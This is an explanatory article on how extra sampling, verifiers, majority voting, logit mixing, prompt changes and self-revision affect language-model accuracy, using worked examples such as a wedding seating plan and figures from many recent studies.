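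Iyengar's later work confirms the ceiling. It also finds that tests accept a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs, with 31 percent for GPT-4o on HumanEval against 1.5 percent for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass (e), while they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right on 10 percent of attempts and the strong one on 90 percent. With Iyengar's values of e, 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, against 3 percent of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to detect.

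### Improving the checker

The ceiling depends on e, so a better checker raises it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that model judges select better answers when they score on a finer scale, repeat their evaluations and assess separate criteria.

Repeating a judgment helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers to 500 competition math problems, and at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine judgments instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgments raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points with four sampled answers and by 4.8 with 64.

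A reward model can instead score the answers, and the software submits the one with the highest score. The result depends on whether the highest scores go to correct answers. More samples give the model more chances to produce an unusual wrong answer that the reward model overrates. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found that reward models have particular trouble with rare wrong answers, and suggested that this is because such answers are too unlike their training examples. The best method also varies with the subject. In Iyengar's comparison, Weaver, a system that combines many weak checkers, gave its highest score to a correct answer on 86 to 93 percent of the math problems, compared with 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA, it did so on only about 43 percent of the problems, fewer than a single judgment got right.

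### When the majority makes the same mistake

Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one, so it needs no separate checker. It suits questions with short answers, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. It wouldn't help the wedding planner much, since two good seating plans can differ.

Taking a vote over more attempts makes the result more likely to be the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of possibilities, the correct answer is the most common one, and a large enough vote will return it. But if 40 percent of attempts make the same mistake, a large vote will almost always return that mistake, whereas a single attempt would be right 30 percent of the time.

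*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the effect of voting on GPQA-Diamond, a particularly hard part of GPQA. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one small model and 65.7 percent for another. The average score can still rise if the gains on other questions are larger, as when one question drops from 20 percent to zero and another rises from 60 percent to 100. But a user who sees only the winning answer can't tell whether voting helped or hurt on that question.

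Strong agreement is not a dependable sign either. Althoubi cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on GPQA-Diamond when more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. (The figure is approximate, as the data came from students' separate runs, which did not record the exact model version.)

Althoubi also tested whether reasoning before answering makes errors more alike, using two Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on 500 math problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7. The greater similarity of errors and the drop in their number roughly canceled out,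 so voting was about as useful as it was without reasoning. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the effect of shared errors as a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. The paper tried to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, but found that this did not work.

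Polling different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, though lucky guesses probably account for part of that. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

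Overriding a majority vote with a second method's answer can correct a wrong answer, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts these rescues and regressions separately, because the change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between them. It found that answers from another model could improve on a weaker model's majority vote, but did not establish any advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

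## Failures that more samples do not repair

When most attempts at a prompt contain the same mistake, the cause may be a single step at which the model gives a wrong token a high probability. New attempts sample from the same probabilities, so getting past that step requires either drawing a correct token by chance or changing the probabilities.

### Why a preferred mistake keeps coming back

Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The software divides the scores by the temperature and turns them into probabilities. The odds between any two tokens then depend only on the difference between their scores:

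odds of A against B = exp((score of A − score of B) / temperature)

If A has the higher score, these odds are above 1 at every temperature. Islah and colleagues therefore call resampling and temperature changes rank-preserving. They can make the top-scoring token more or less dominant, but they can't make another token the most likely.

Suppose the model has seated six of the wedding guests correctly and must name the seventh. Anna would fit, but Ben, whose score is 3 points higher, would make the plan impossible to finish. If these are the only two options and nothing else can go wrong, the chances are as follows.

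| Temperature | Chance of Ben (wrong) | Chance of Anna (right) | Chance that ten attempts include Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 5% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 12% | 72% |

In a real attempt, raising the temperature to fix one step also makes mistakes more likely at all the other tokens. It looks like an easy remedy here only because the example has a single risky step.

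The software may also discard unlikely tokens before it draws one. For their initial attempts, Islah and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up 95 percent of the probability. At a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0, Ben alone has more than 95 percent of the probability, so the software would discard Anna and she would never appear, however many attempts the model made.

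However, the ranking is fixed only for the same preceding text. If an attempt seats the guests in a different order, the model computes different scores and may never have to choose between Ben and Anna. Ranking the wrong option first at one step therefore makes success less likely, but not necessarily impossible.

### Changing the ranking

To put a different token first, Islah and colleagues mix the model's scores with those of an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before its final training:

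mixed score = α × trained model's score + (1 − α) × earlier checkpoint's score

They set α to 0.7, so Ben's 3-point lead in the trained model counts for 2.1. If the checkpoint prefers Anna by 8 points, her lead counts for 2.4, and she moves into first place with a probability of 57 percent. She moves ahead only if the checkpoint prefers her by more than 7 points. If the checkpoint also prefers Ben, no mixture of the two models will put Anna first.

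It is unclear how strong the intervention was. The main text gives the 70 percent weight to the trained model, but an appendix table gives it to the checkpoint. If the table is correct, a preference for Anna of just 1.3 points would be enough.

Islah and colleagues tried mixing at every token, at one random position, and at one position where the trained model diverged unusually far from the checkpoint. They compared these with a plain retry and with raising the temperature to 1.5 only at the position of unusual divergence.

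### Which failures responded

Islah and colleagues tested small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which they had trained further on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. The tasks were predicting the output of short Python programs (CruxEval), grade-school math (GSM8K) and science questions (GPQA). Each model normally made ten attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

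Across ten combinations of model and task, 1,625 problems failed at least once, and 718 of them failed on all ten attempts. Islah and colleagues had results for the interventions on 1,423 of the 1,625:

- For 43 percent, a retry was enough.
- For 37 percent (528 problems), a retry succeeded no more than half the time, and at least one other intervention had a success rate at least five percentage points higher.
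- For 20 percent, none of the interventions worked.

The problems in the last group may be solvable under other conditions. Islah and colleagues did not give the models documents, larger budgets or help from a much stronger system, and they limited each attempt to 2,048 tokens. They also did not test models with 7 billion parameters or more, so the three percentages may be quite different for current large models.

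In one of their examples, a model got stuck predicting the output of a program that counts how often each letter in a list occurs. It began by stating that the output was the original list, then counted the letters correctly in its reasoning, but still gave the original list as its final answer. Three retries failed, as did mixing in the checkpoint's scores at a single position. Raising the temperature at the suspect position worked, even though that leaves the ranking of candidate tokens unchanged.

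Another example is less convincing because there was no faulty reasoning to repair. The model gave the correct output of a program but wrote "Return value" in front of it, so the automatic checker marked it wrong. An intervention that removed those words counted as a rescue.

Better results after mixing also don't prove that the mixture repaired the trained model's reasoning, because the earlier checkpoint may be better at the task. In a separate test on 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 38 percent, the checkpoint alone solved 66 percent, and the best mixture solved 72 percent, so switching to the checkpoint would have achieved most of the gain. The second model also didn't have to be an earlier version of the first. On 77 problems, mixing in scores from the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B rescued about as many as mixing in the checkpoint's, at roughly 50 percent each.

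Islah and colleagues also checked whether mixing had changed the top-ranked token at the suspect position. It had in at least 93 percent of successful repairs and at least 95 percent of failed ones. A change in ranking may be necessary for some repairs, but it doesn't explain why one succeeds and another fails.

### Choosing an intervention from the failed attempts

Trying every intervention on every failure would be expensive. Islah and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose, using token probabilities from the failed attempts instead of reading the text. At each token, they compare how probable it was under the trained model and under the checkpoint:

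signal = (log of trained probability − log of checkpoint probability − average) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation cover the tokens that the trained model could have written at that point. A high signal means that the trained model's choice was unusually far from what the checkpoint would have favored, and negative values count as zero. Three features summarize each failed attempt:

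- Spread is the share of tokens with a signal above zero.
- Concentration is the highest signal divided by the average signal.
- Steerability measures how much the trained model's scores vary at the token with the highest signal, weighted by probability. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability, since a change of temperature then makes little difference.

Grouping the problems by these features produced four types of failure. Three retries rescued 39.6 percent of problems in the type with a sharp spike in the signal, and 65.1 percent in the type with no dominant pattern. The features therefore give some indication of where retrying helps, but the types also differ in subject. About 80 percent of the type with a spike came from the two smallest models' attempts at GPQA, while much of the type with no dominant pattern came from grade-school math. The difference in rescue rates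 may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

Each type also contains both easy and hard problems. A single retry succeeded on 21.6 percent of problems of the first type and 48.3 percent of the second. If every problem within a type had the same chance of success on each retry, three retries would have solved 52 and 86 percent. The actual figures are much lower because some problems in both types kept failing.

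The routing rule puts the three features on a common scale and acts on the highest. If spread is highest, it mixes at every token. If concentration is highest, it mixes at the suspect position, and if steerability is highest, it raises the temperature at that position. If all three are below average, it mixes at a random position, so the rule never leads to a plain retry.

| Problems | Change in success rate compared with a retry |
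|---|---|
| The 37 percent for which another intervention did better | +12.2 percentage points |
| All other failed problems | −7.2 percentage points |
| Whole pool | +0.01 percentage points |

In the first row, the success rate rose from 16.3 to 28.5 percent. But Islah and colleagues selected those problems because retries had done badly and another approach had done better, so almost any alternative to retrying should look good on them. Choosing among the three interventions at random gained 10.2 points on the same problems, so the features account for about two points of the improvement.

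The gain is also hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which failures belong to that group. Islah and colleagues tried to predict which ones do and send the remaining problems to a retry, but none of the versions they tested did better overall. The three features also could not identify the best intervention for individual problems. On 507 problems where one intervention was clearly best, always choosing a retry was right 50.5 percent of the time, and predicting from the features was right 50.1 percent.

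### How far resampling gets with a larger budget

For two of the ten combinations, Islah and colleagues compared 64 ordinary attempts per problem with three attempts using chosen interventions. They had picked the best intervention for each type of failure using results from the same problems, which favored the interventions. However, the retries benefited from running at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

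On 220 program-output problems, the three interventions rescued 65.0 percent. Ten ordinary attempts rescued 65.4 percent, and 64 attempts rescued 77.7 percent. Of the 17 problems of the type that retries had handled worst, 64 attempts solved 12 and the interventions solved nine. Islah and colleagues conclude that the idea of a locked wrong step does not hold at this budget. They estimate that three interventions use about as much computing as four ordinary attempts, so the interventions' advantage was that they needed less computing, not that they solved problems resampling couldn't.

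Many failures that persist after a few retries can still be repaired by sampling, but it takes many samples because each attempt has a small, nonzero chance of success.

### Changing the prompt

Mixing scores requires access to the probabilities of two models, which users of commercial systems rarely have. They can still change the scores by changing the prompt, because the scores depend on the preceding text.

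Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, tested this on Boolean satisfiability problems, logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether any combination of true and false values for a set of variables meets every condition in a list. The model can prove that the answer is yes by finding one such combination, but to prove that the answer is no, it has to rule out every combination, for example by splitting the puzzle into cases and finding a contradiction in each.

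Meta's Llama3-70B often searched for a working combination even when none existed. On puzzles of suitable difficulty, it was right 52.6 percent of the time when a combination existed, but only 15.9 percent when none did. Sourav and Balwani reran 52 cases in which it had wrongly answered that one existed. Prompting it to solve the puzzle again from scratch and double-check its reasoning corrected six of them, while prompting it to split the puzzle into cases, follow the consequences and look for contradictions corrected 44.

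Random guessing would correct about half of the wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, so correcting only six of 52 is strong evidence of a stable error. The 44 corrections are harder to interpret because the second prompt also told the model that its previous answer had been yes and that the puzzle might have no solution. The right answer was no in all 52 cases and the scoring did not check the proofs, so the model may have found the contradictions or merely followed the hint. Running the same prompt on puzzles that do have solutions would help separate the two explanations, because a model that follows the hint would start getting those wrong.

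Sourav and Balwani point out that they used the known answers to select the failures, and that the second prompt was longer and more detailed than the first. Their result shows that a different instruction can reverse a stable wrong answer, but it doesn't provide a way to decide when to give that instruction.

### Recognizing a stable error

Comparing the wrong answers from several attempts is the simplest way to look for a stable error. If eight out of ten attempts at a seating puzzle put Ben in the same impossible place, the model is probably strongly biased toward putting him there. If the mistakes are all different, no single step explains them.

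Wrong answers can also vary when the model has little chance of finding the correct one. Ten guesses at the museum clock's serial number may all differ because the model has no information about it. Comparing wrong answers can therefore reveal a repeated mistake, but it can't show whether the model can solve the prompt.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a stable error within a single attempt. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token, for example by the margin between the two most probable tokens. They then test whether uncertainty in the first part of the attempt predicts a wrong answer better than uncertainty over the whole attempt. If it does, they call the pattern committed failure and suggest that the model settled on a wrong path early. If the prediction keeps improving to the end, they call it persistent uncertainty.

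Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set as committed and nine as persistent, with some test sets split by difficulty. The advantage of the early part was small, averaging 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report that the difference was positive in all 14 committed cases, but this is not independent confirmation because their definition of a committed case required a positive difference.

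The classification does not carry over from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed persistent uncertainty on grade-school math but committed failure on competition math. Each label also describes a model's results on a whole test set, so a user can't use it to predict whether the model will repeat a particular wrong answer.

For three of the combinations, Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each GPQA question. Agreement among the answers scored about 0.78 at identifying failures, while uncertainty within a single attempt scored about 0.42. Agreement was the better signal even for the model they had classified as committed, although their theory predicts that it should be unreliable there. Combining the two signals raised the scores by 0.026 to 0.045, but there were fewer than 200 questions, so those gains could be due to chance.

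Measuring uncertainty may still reduce the number of samples needed. For Google's Gemma4-31B, Thoria and colleagues could skip the extra samples on the 30 percent of questions with the most confident single attempts and still catch nearly all the failures. But they excluded some combinations where the model failed very often or very rarely, because the signals did not reliably predict failure in those cases. The method is therefore least tested on prompts that a model almost always gets wrong. It also needs token probabilities, and the commercial models they tested gave probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

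Sourav and Balwani used only the visible reasoning. A program labeled each sentence by its role, such as planning, assigning values, checking, backtracking or giving the answer. They first compared wrong attempts by Llama3-8B with correct ones by Qwen3-14B on the same puzzles. The wrong attempts were less than half as long, had a larger share of checking sentences, and began answering earlier.

Most of these differences depended on the model. When Sourav and Balwani compared wrong and correct attempts by Llama3-8B alone, the wrong ones were slightly longer on average and contained slightly less checking. More frequent backtracking was the clearest sign of a wrong attempt in all three models they examined this way.

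A warning system based on such features flagged 80 percent of Llama3-8B's wrong attempts before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead. For Llama3-70B, it flagged only 36 percent, typically with no advance notice. Even the 80 percent figure is hard to judge because Sourav and Balwani don't report how many correct attempts the system flagged, and a system that flagged every attempt would catch all the wrong ones.

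The features were even worse at predicting errors before the answer on puzzles with no solution, where Llama3-70B's errors were so stable. Sourav and Balwani measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong attempt would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, with 50 percent meaning guesswork. For the three models tested, the chance was 80 to 91 percent when they used the whole attempt but left out features tied to the answer itself, and 51 to 57 percent when they used only the sentences before the answer.

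## What happens when a model revises its answer without new information

Showing a model its earlier answer can change which token ranks first, just as changing the prompt can. In self-refinement, the model criticizes that answer, then writes a new version using the question, the old answer and the criticism. The software can repeat these two steps any number of times. Some versions skip the written criticism and prompt the model to look again. If the earlier answer seats Ben beside someone he has to avoid, the model must find the mistake by itself.

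Madaan and colleagues popularized having a model revise its own answers with a 2023 method called Self-Refine. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the disagreement that followed. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning problems without outside feedback. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues argued that researchers often overstated self-correction because their setups were impractical or their comparisons unfair. Some of the reported gains depended on reference answers. If software checks each answer against the reference and stops as soon as the model is right, the model can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But this has little practical use, since anyone who has the reference answer doesn't need the model.

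### Fix rate and break rate

The fix rate, r, is the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures r, which it calls the critique score, and 1 − b, which it calls the confidence level.

If the system rewrites only the answers it judges to be wrong, each rate is a product of two chances. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets this out:

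r = chance of flagging a wrong answer × chance of repairing it once flagged

b = chance of flagging a right answer × chance of spoiling it once flagged

A model that flags 60 percent of its bad seating arrangements and repairs 30 percent of those has a fix rate of 18 percent. For the museum clock, the fix rate is nearly zero even if the model flags every number it invented, because it has no way to correct them.

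If A is the share of answers that are right before the revision, A(1 − b) of all answers are right and stay right, while (1 − A)r are wrong and become right. Therefore

next accuracy = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)r

Suppose 30 out of 100 seatings are good, with r = 20 percent and b = 10 percent. The revision fixes 14 and breaks three, which leaves 41 good ones. A second round brings the total to about 49. The gains shrink because each round has fewer bad seatings to fix and more good ones to break. They stop when fixes and breaks balance, so that Ab = (1 − A)r, which gives

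resting point = r/(r + b)

Here, repeated revision moves accuracy toward 67 percent. A model that started at 90 percent would fall toward that same level, so revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below it.

The September 2026 study *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* includes two cases with the same fix rate and opposite results. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers on grade-school math, and Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. The smaller model broke 19 percent of its right answers but gained 25.5 percentage points, because it started at only 17 percent. The larger one broke just 5 percent but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89 percent, slightly above its resting point of about 87. (A score of 17 percent is suspiciously low for grade-school math. Part of the gain may come from the second prompt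 producing answers in a form that the scoring software could read.)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the resting point and showed that each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − b − r, which is 0.7 for the seatings. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models, all from 2024 or earlier.

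Constant rates are a simplification, because each prompt has its own rates. Suppose that half of 100 wrong answers have a 50 percent chance of being fixed in each round, and the other half have none. The first round fixes 25 percent of the answers. The second fixes only 17 percent of those still wrong, because most of them can't be fixed. If revision never broke a right answer, a constant fix rate of 25 percent would eventually bring accuracy to 100 percent, but in this example half of the answers would stay wrong. Yang and colleagues allow each question its own rates at first, and assume constant ones only when they average over a whole test set.

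### Fixes that a fresh attempt would also produce

A model that turns wrong answers into right ones seems to be correcting itself, but a model that has never seen its first answer will do the same. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, half have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The first attempt gets 450 of the easy prompts and 50 of the hard ones right, for an accuracy of 50 percent. Now discard every answer and ask again:

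| First answer | Prompts | Right the second time | Wrong the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, easy prompt | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Right, hard prompt | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong, easy prompt | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong, hard prompt | 450 | 45 | 405 |

The second attempt corrects 90 of the 500 wrong answers, or 18 percent, but it also makes 90 of the 500 right answers wrong, so accuracy stays at 50 percent. If a researcher reported only the 90 corrections, simply generating a new answer could look like self-correction.

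If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − p)p, which equals the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one, p(1 − p). This is true for every prompt, so across any mixture of prompts, regeneration fixes as many answers as it breaks on average and leaves the expected accuracy unchanged.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025), a Claude model detected only 10 percent of its errors on a set of math problems but corrected 29 percent of its errors when it revised. It may have corrected some undetected errors simply by solving the problems again. Li also found that the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent of its errors and the stronger DeepSeek only 16.7 percent, and suggested that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. But DeepSeek was right on 94 percent of 500 problems, which leaves about 30 errors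 and five corrections, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even when a second pass corrects more answers than it spoils, the first answers may not have helped. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) tested this in *Revision or Re-Solving?* by having one model revise another's drafts. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3 percent, and Gemini Flash scored 87.4 percent when it revised GPT-4o-mini's answers. Gemini Flash scored 89.9 percent without any draft and 90.4 percent when it reviewed a meaningless placeholder in the same format. The whole 54-point improvement was therefore consistent with a better model solving the questions afresh. In self-refinement, the same model writes the draft and the revision, so it can't gain from a better reviser, but comparing its revisions with fresh attempts is just as necessary.

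### Models and people revising the same answers

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, made that comparison and gave people the same tasks. Each model or person answered a question, then saw it again with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The first task was to choose which of four explanations best fitted a given answer to a math question, even if that answer was wrong (709 questions). The second was to answer questions about the order of events (250 questions). The third was to rate the sentiment of a movie review from 1 to 10 (908 reviews), scored by the average squared distance from the true rating.

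Tao and colleagues ran each of five models ten times in two ways. In one, the model revised its first answer, and in the other it answered again without seeing the first one.

| Model | Explanations, accuracy: fresh → revised | Order of events, accuracy: fresh → revised | Ratings, squared error: fresh → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8% → 74.2% | 47.1% → 47.5% | 1.75 → 1.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7% → 76.2% | 49.4% → 49.0% | 1.97 → 2.24 |
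| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% → 80.9% | 53.0% → 54.8% | 1.59 → 2.05 |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% → 79.2% | 52.6% → 52.8% | 1.74 → 2.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% → 95.4% | 54.0% → 53.6% | 1.81 → 1.96 |

On the two tasks with definite answers, eight of the ten differences between revision and a fresh attempt could be chance. In the other two, Claude did significantly worse with revision on the explanations and significantly better on the order of events. Tao and colleagues write that revision never did significantly better than a fresh attempt, but the order-of-events result in their table is an exception. On the ratings, revision increased the error of all five models, by 8 to 29 percent. Tao and colleagues suggest that the revised ratings drifted toward the models' default predictions, though they don't rule out other causes.

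People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83 to 88 percent on the explanations and from 38 to 40 percent on the order of events, and their squared error on the ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and more of their changes were improvements. But their first ratings were less accurate than every model's, so they had more room to improve. Their revised ratings were about as accurate as the models' revised ratings.

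The instructions probably caused some of the damage to the ratings. They described the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when it was the model's own, and told the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead asked the models to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised far fewer ratings and the loss shrank but did not disappear.

On the explanations, the models changed their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, which Tao and colleagues take as evidence that the models detect errors. Plain regeneration would produce a similar ratio. It fixes as many answers as it breaks, so when most answers are right, wrong answers must change at a higher rate, at least A/(1 − A) times that of right ones, where A is the model's accuracy. That minimum is 3 at an accuracy of 75 percent and 18 at 94.8 percent, the initial scores of the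 weakest and strongest models.

To separate detecting errors from repairing them, Tao and colleagues also told each model whether its first answer was right. This outside feedback didn't reveal the correct choice. The models then kept at least 97 percent of their right answers but had more trouble repairing the wrong ones. Choosing at random among the three remaining explanations would repair a third of them. Mistral and Llama repaired only 17 percent, while GPT-4o repaired 33 percent, Claude 37 percent and DeepSeek-R1 41 percent.

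Further rounds added almost nothing. With up to five passes on the explanations, nearly all of the change came in the first revision.

In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeat the explanations task five times with each of two newer models. Revision lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.8 to 96.4 percent and GPT-5.2's from 84.2 to 83.1 percent. They conclude that the problem persists in stronger systems, but the evidence is weak because the appendix covers only one of the three tasks and doesn't compare revision with a fresh attempt.

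### Whether more computation can replace new information

Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that, without outside information, a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer by reading its own. They express this in bits:

gain = log₂(probability of the correct answer after revision / probability before)

A fall in accuracy from 80 to 79 percent is a loss of about 0.02 bits. This measure is accuracy in different units, so the near-zero gains are not separate evidence for the argument.

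The argument holds for an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion the question allows. A math problem fully determines its answer, so such a reasoner would have no uncertainty to reduce. But a real model can be uncertain because it hasn't done enough of the work, or did it badly. Somebody who divides 391 by 17 and gets 21 can multiply 21 by 17, get 357, and see that the answer is wrong without any new information.

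The human results also count against the argument. People who revised their own answers received no outside information either, so if they improved, the lack of it can't fully explain why the models didn't. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from these people, because Tao and colleagues combine them with people who revised someone else's answer in the figures on how far people agreed. Those who revised someone else's answer did have new information, namely the other person's answer.

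Stav and colleagues chose some tasks where a model should be able to check its own work. One was Boolean satisfiability, the kind of logic puzzle that Sourav and Balwani used, in which a working combination is hard to find but can be checked one condition at a time. The other tests in the table below are BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Both rows use multiple-choice questions. The fix and break rates are calculated from the published counts.

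| Model and test | Accuracy before → after | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, puzzles | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, puzzles | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

Across five models, revision corrected about two-thirds of the errors on the puzzles and made almost no right answers wrong. Generating new answers from scratch would have made about as many answers wrong as it corrected. On the exam, Claude Haiku changed over three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose slightly because it started with eight times as many wrong answers as right ones. The gain could be due to chance, and so much change in both directions looks more like guessing again than finding errors.

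Revision improved the models' results on the puzzles, which contradicts the claim that revision without outside information can't help. No outside information entered the second pass, so the gain must have come from the extra computation or the new instruction. The gain doesn't show that the old answer was useful, however. Stav and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero and did not compare revision with a longer first attempt, which might have done as well.

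Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the BBEH tasks by how easily an answer could be checked. Revision tended to help more on tasks with easier checks, with a correlation of 0.65. It made a negligible difference or hurt performance on tasks such as movie recommendation, where there was little to check and little need for reasoning.

More deliberate checking may help too. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks mathematical answers forward and backward, reports that 261 wrong answers were corrected and 22 right answers became wrong. Another 27 wrong answers became right, then went wrong again in a later round. So a method that fixes more answers than it breaks can still lose a correct answer by continuing too long.

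### Why models break correct answers

Going on too long is a particular risk when the model itself decides when to stop. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write their reasoning one step at a time. Each model then judged its own answer. If it thought the answer was wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. The loop ended when the model accepted an answer, failed to find a faulty step, or reached a limit on rounds.

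On average, the models flagged 68 percent of their wrong answers but also 33 percent of their right ones. By the end of the loop, they had made 10.9 percent of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2 percent of the initially wrong ones. If every run of the loop had these rates, repeated runs would move accuracy toward 36 percent, so the loop would lower the accuracy of any model that started above that level.

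Samanta and colleagues tried taking nine judgments instead of one:

| When the loop continued | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment said "wrong" | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine said "wrong" | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine said "wrong" | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine said "wrong" | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A stricter rule protected more right answers but prevented more fixes. Under every rule, the break rate was higher than the fix rate.

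The models also seemed to get worse at leaving right answers alone as the rounds went on. They recognized a much smaller share of right answers as right on problems that left the loop after more rounds. Part of this decline comes from how Samanta and colleagues grouped the problems. If the model accepts a right answer at once, the problem leaves the loop, so the later groups contain only problems on which the model has already rejected at least one answer. The decline therefore doesn't prove that repeated checking makes a model a worse judge of the same answer.

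How the loop ended was a better guide to whether to trust its result. When the model accepted its final answer, the loop had changed only 2.5 percent of the initially right answers to wrong ones. That share was 51 percent when the model flagged a possible error but couldn't find a faulty step, and 77 percent when it ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues therefore restored the original answer in the last two cases, and the loop then corrected more answers than it made wrong in almost every round.

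*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* tested 29 openly available models on three tasks, though not every model on every task, and found that the effect of revision varied widely. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. A score can also stay nearly the same for different reasons. OLMo-3-7B solved the same 533 math problems before and after revision because the software kept every original answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 right ones wrong, so its score fell only slightly.

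The wording of the request also mattered. On the yes-or-no questions, a neutral instruction to double-check did the least damage on average. When instructions pushed the model to switch, it corrected more wrong answers, but the number of correct answers it changed to wrong ones rose by even more.

The same study trained small programs to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 percent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0 percent. But on the cause-and-effect questions, revision would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56 to 84 percent, and with the program it stayed at 56. The paper treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that all the programs were tested on questions they had not trained on.

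### Revision in newer models

Recent reasoning models often reconsider an answer before they give it, which may leave less for a separate revision to improve. Stav and colleagues suggest this is one reason Google's Gemini Pro models gained little from revision outside the logic puzzles. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2 to 35.4 percent after correcting 16 percent of its wrong answers and changing 27 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 97 percent of the logic puzzles at the first attempt and all of them after revision.

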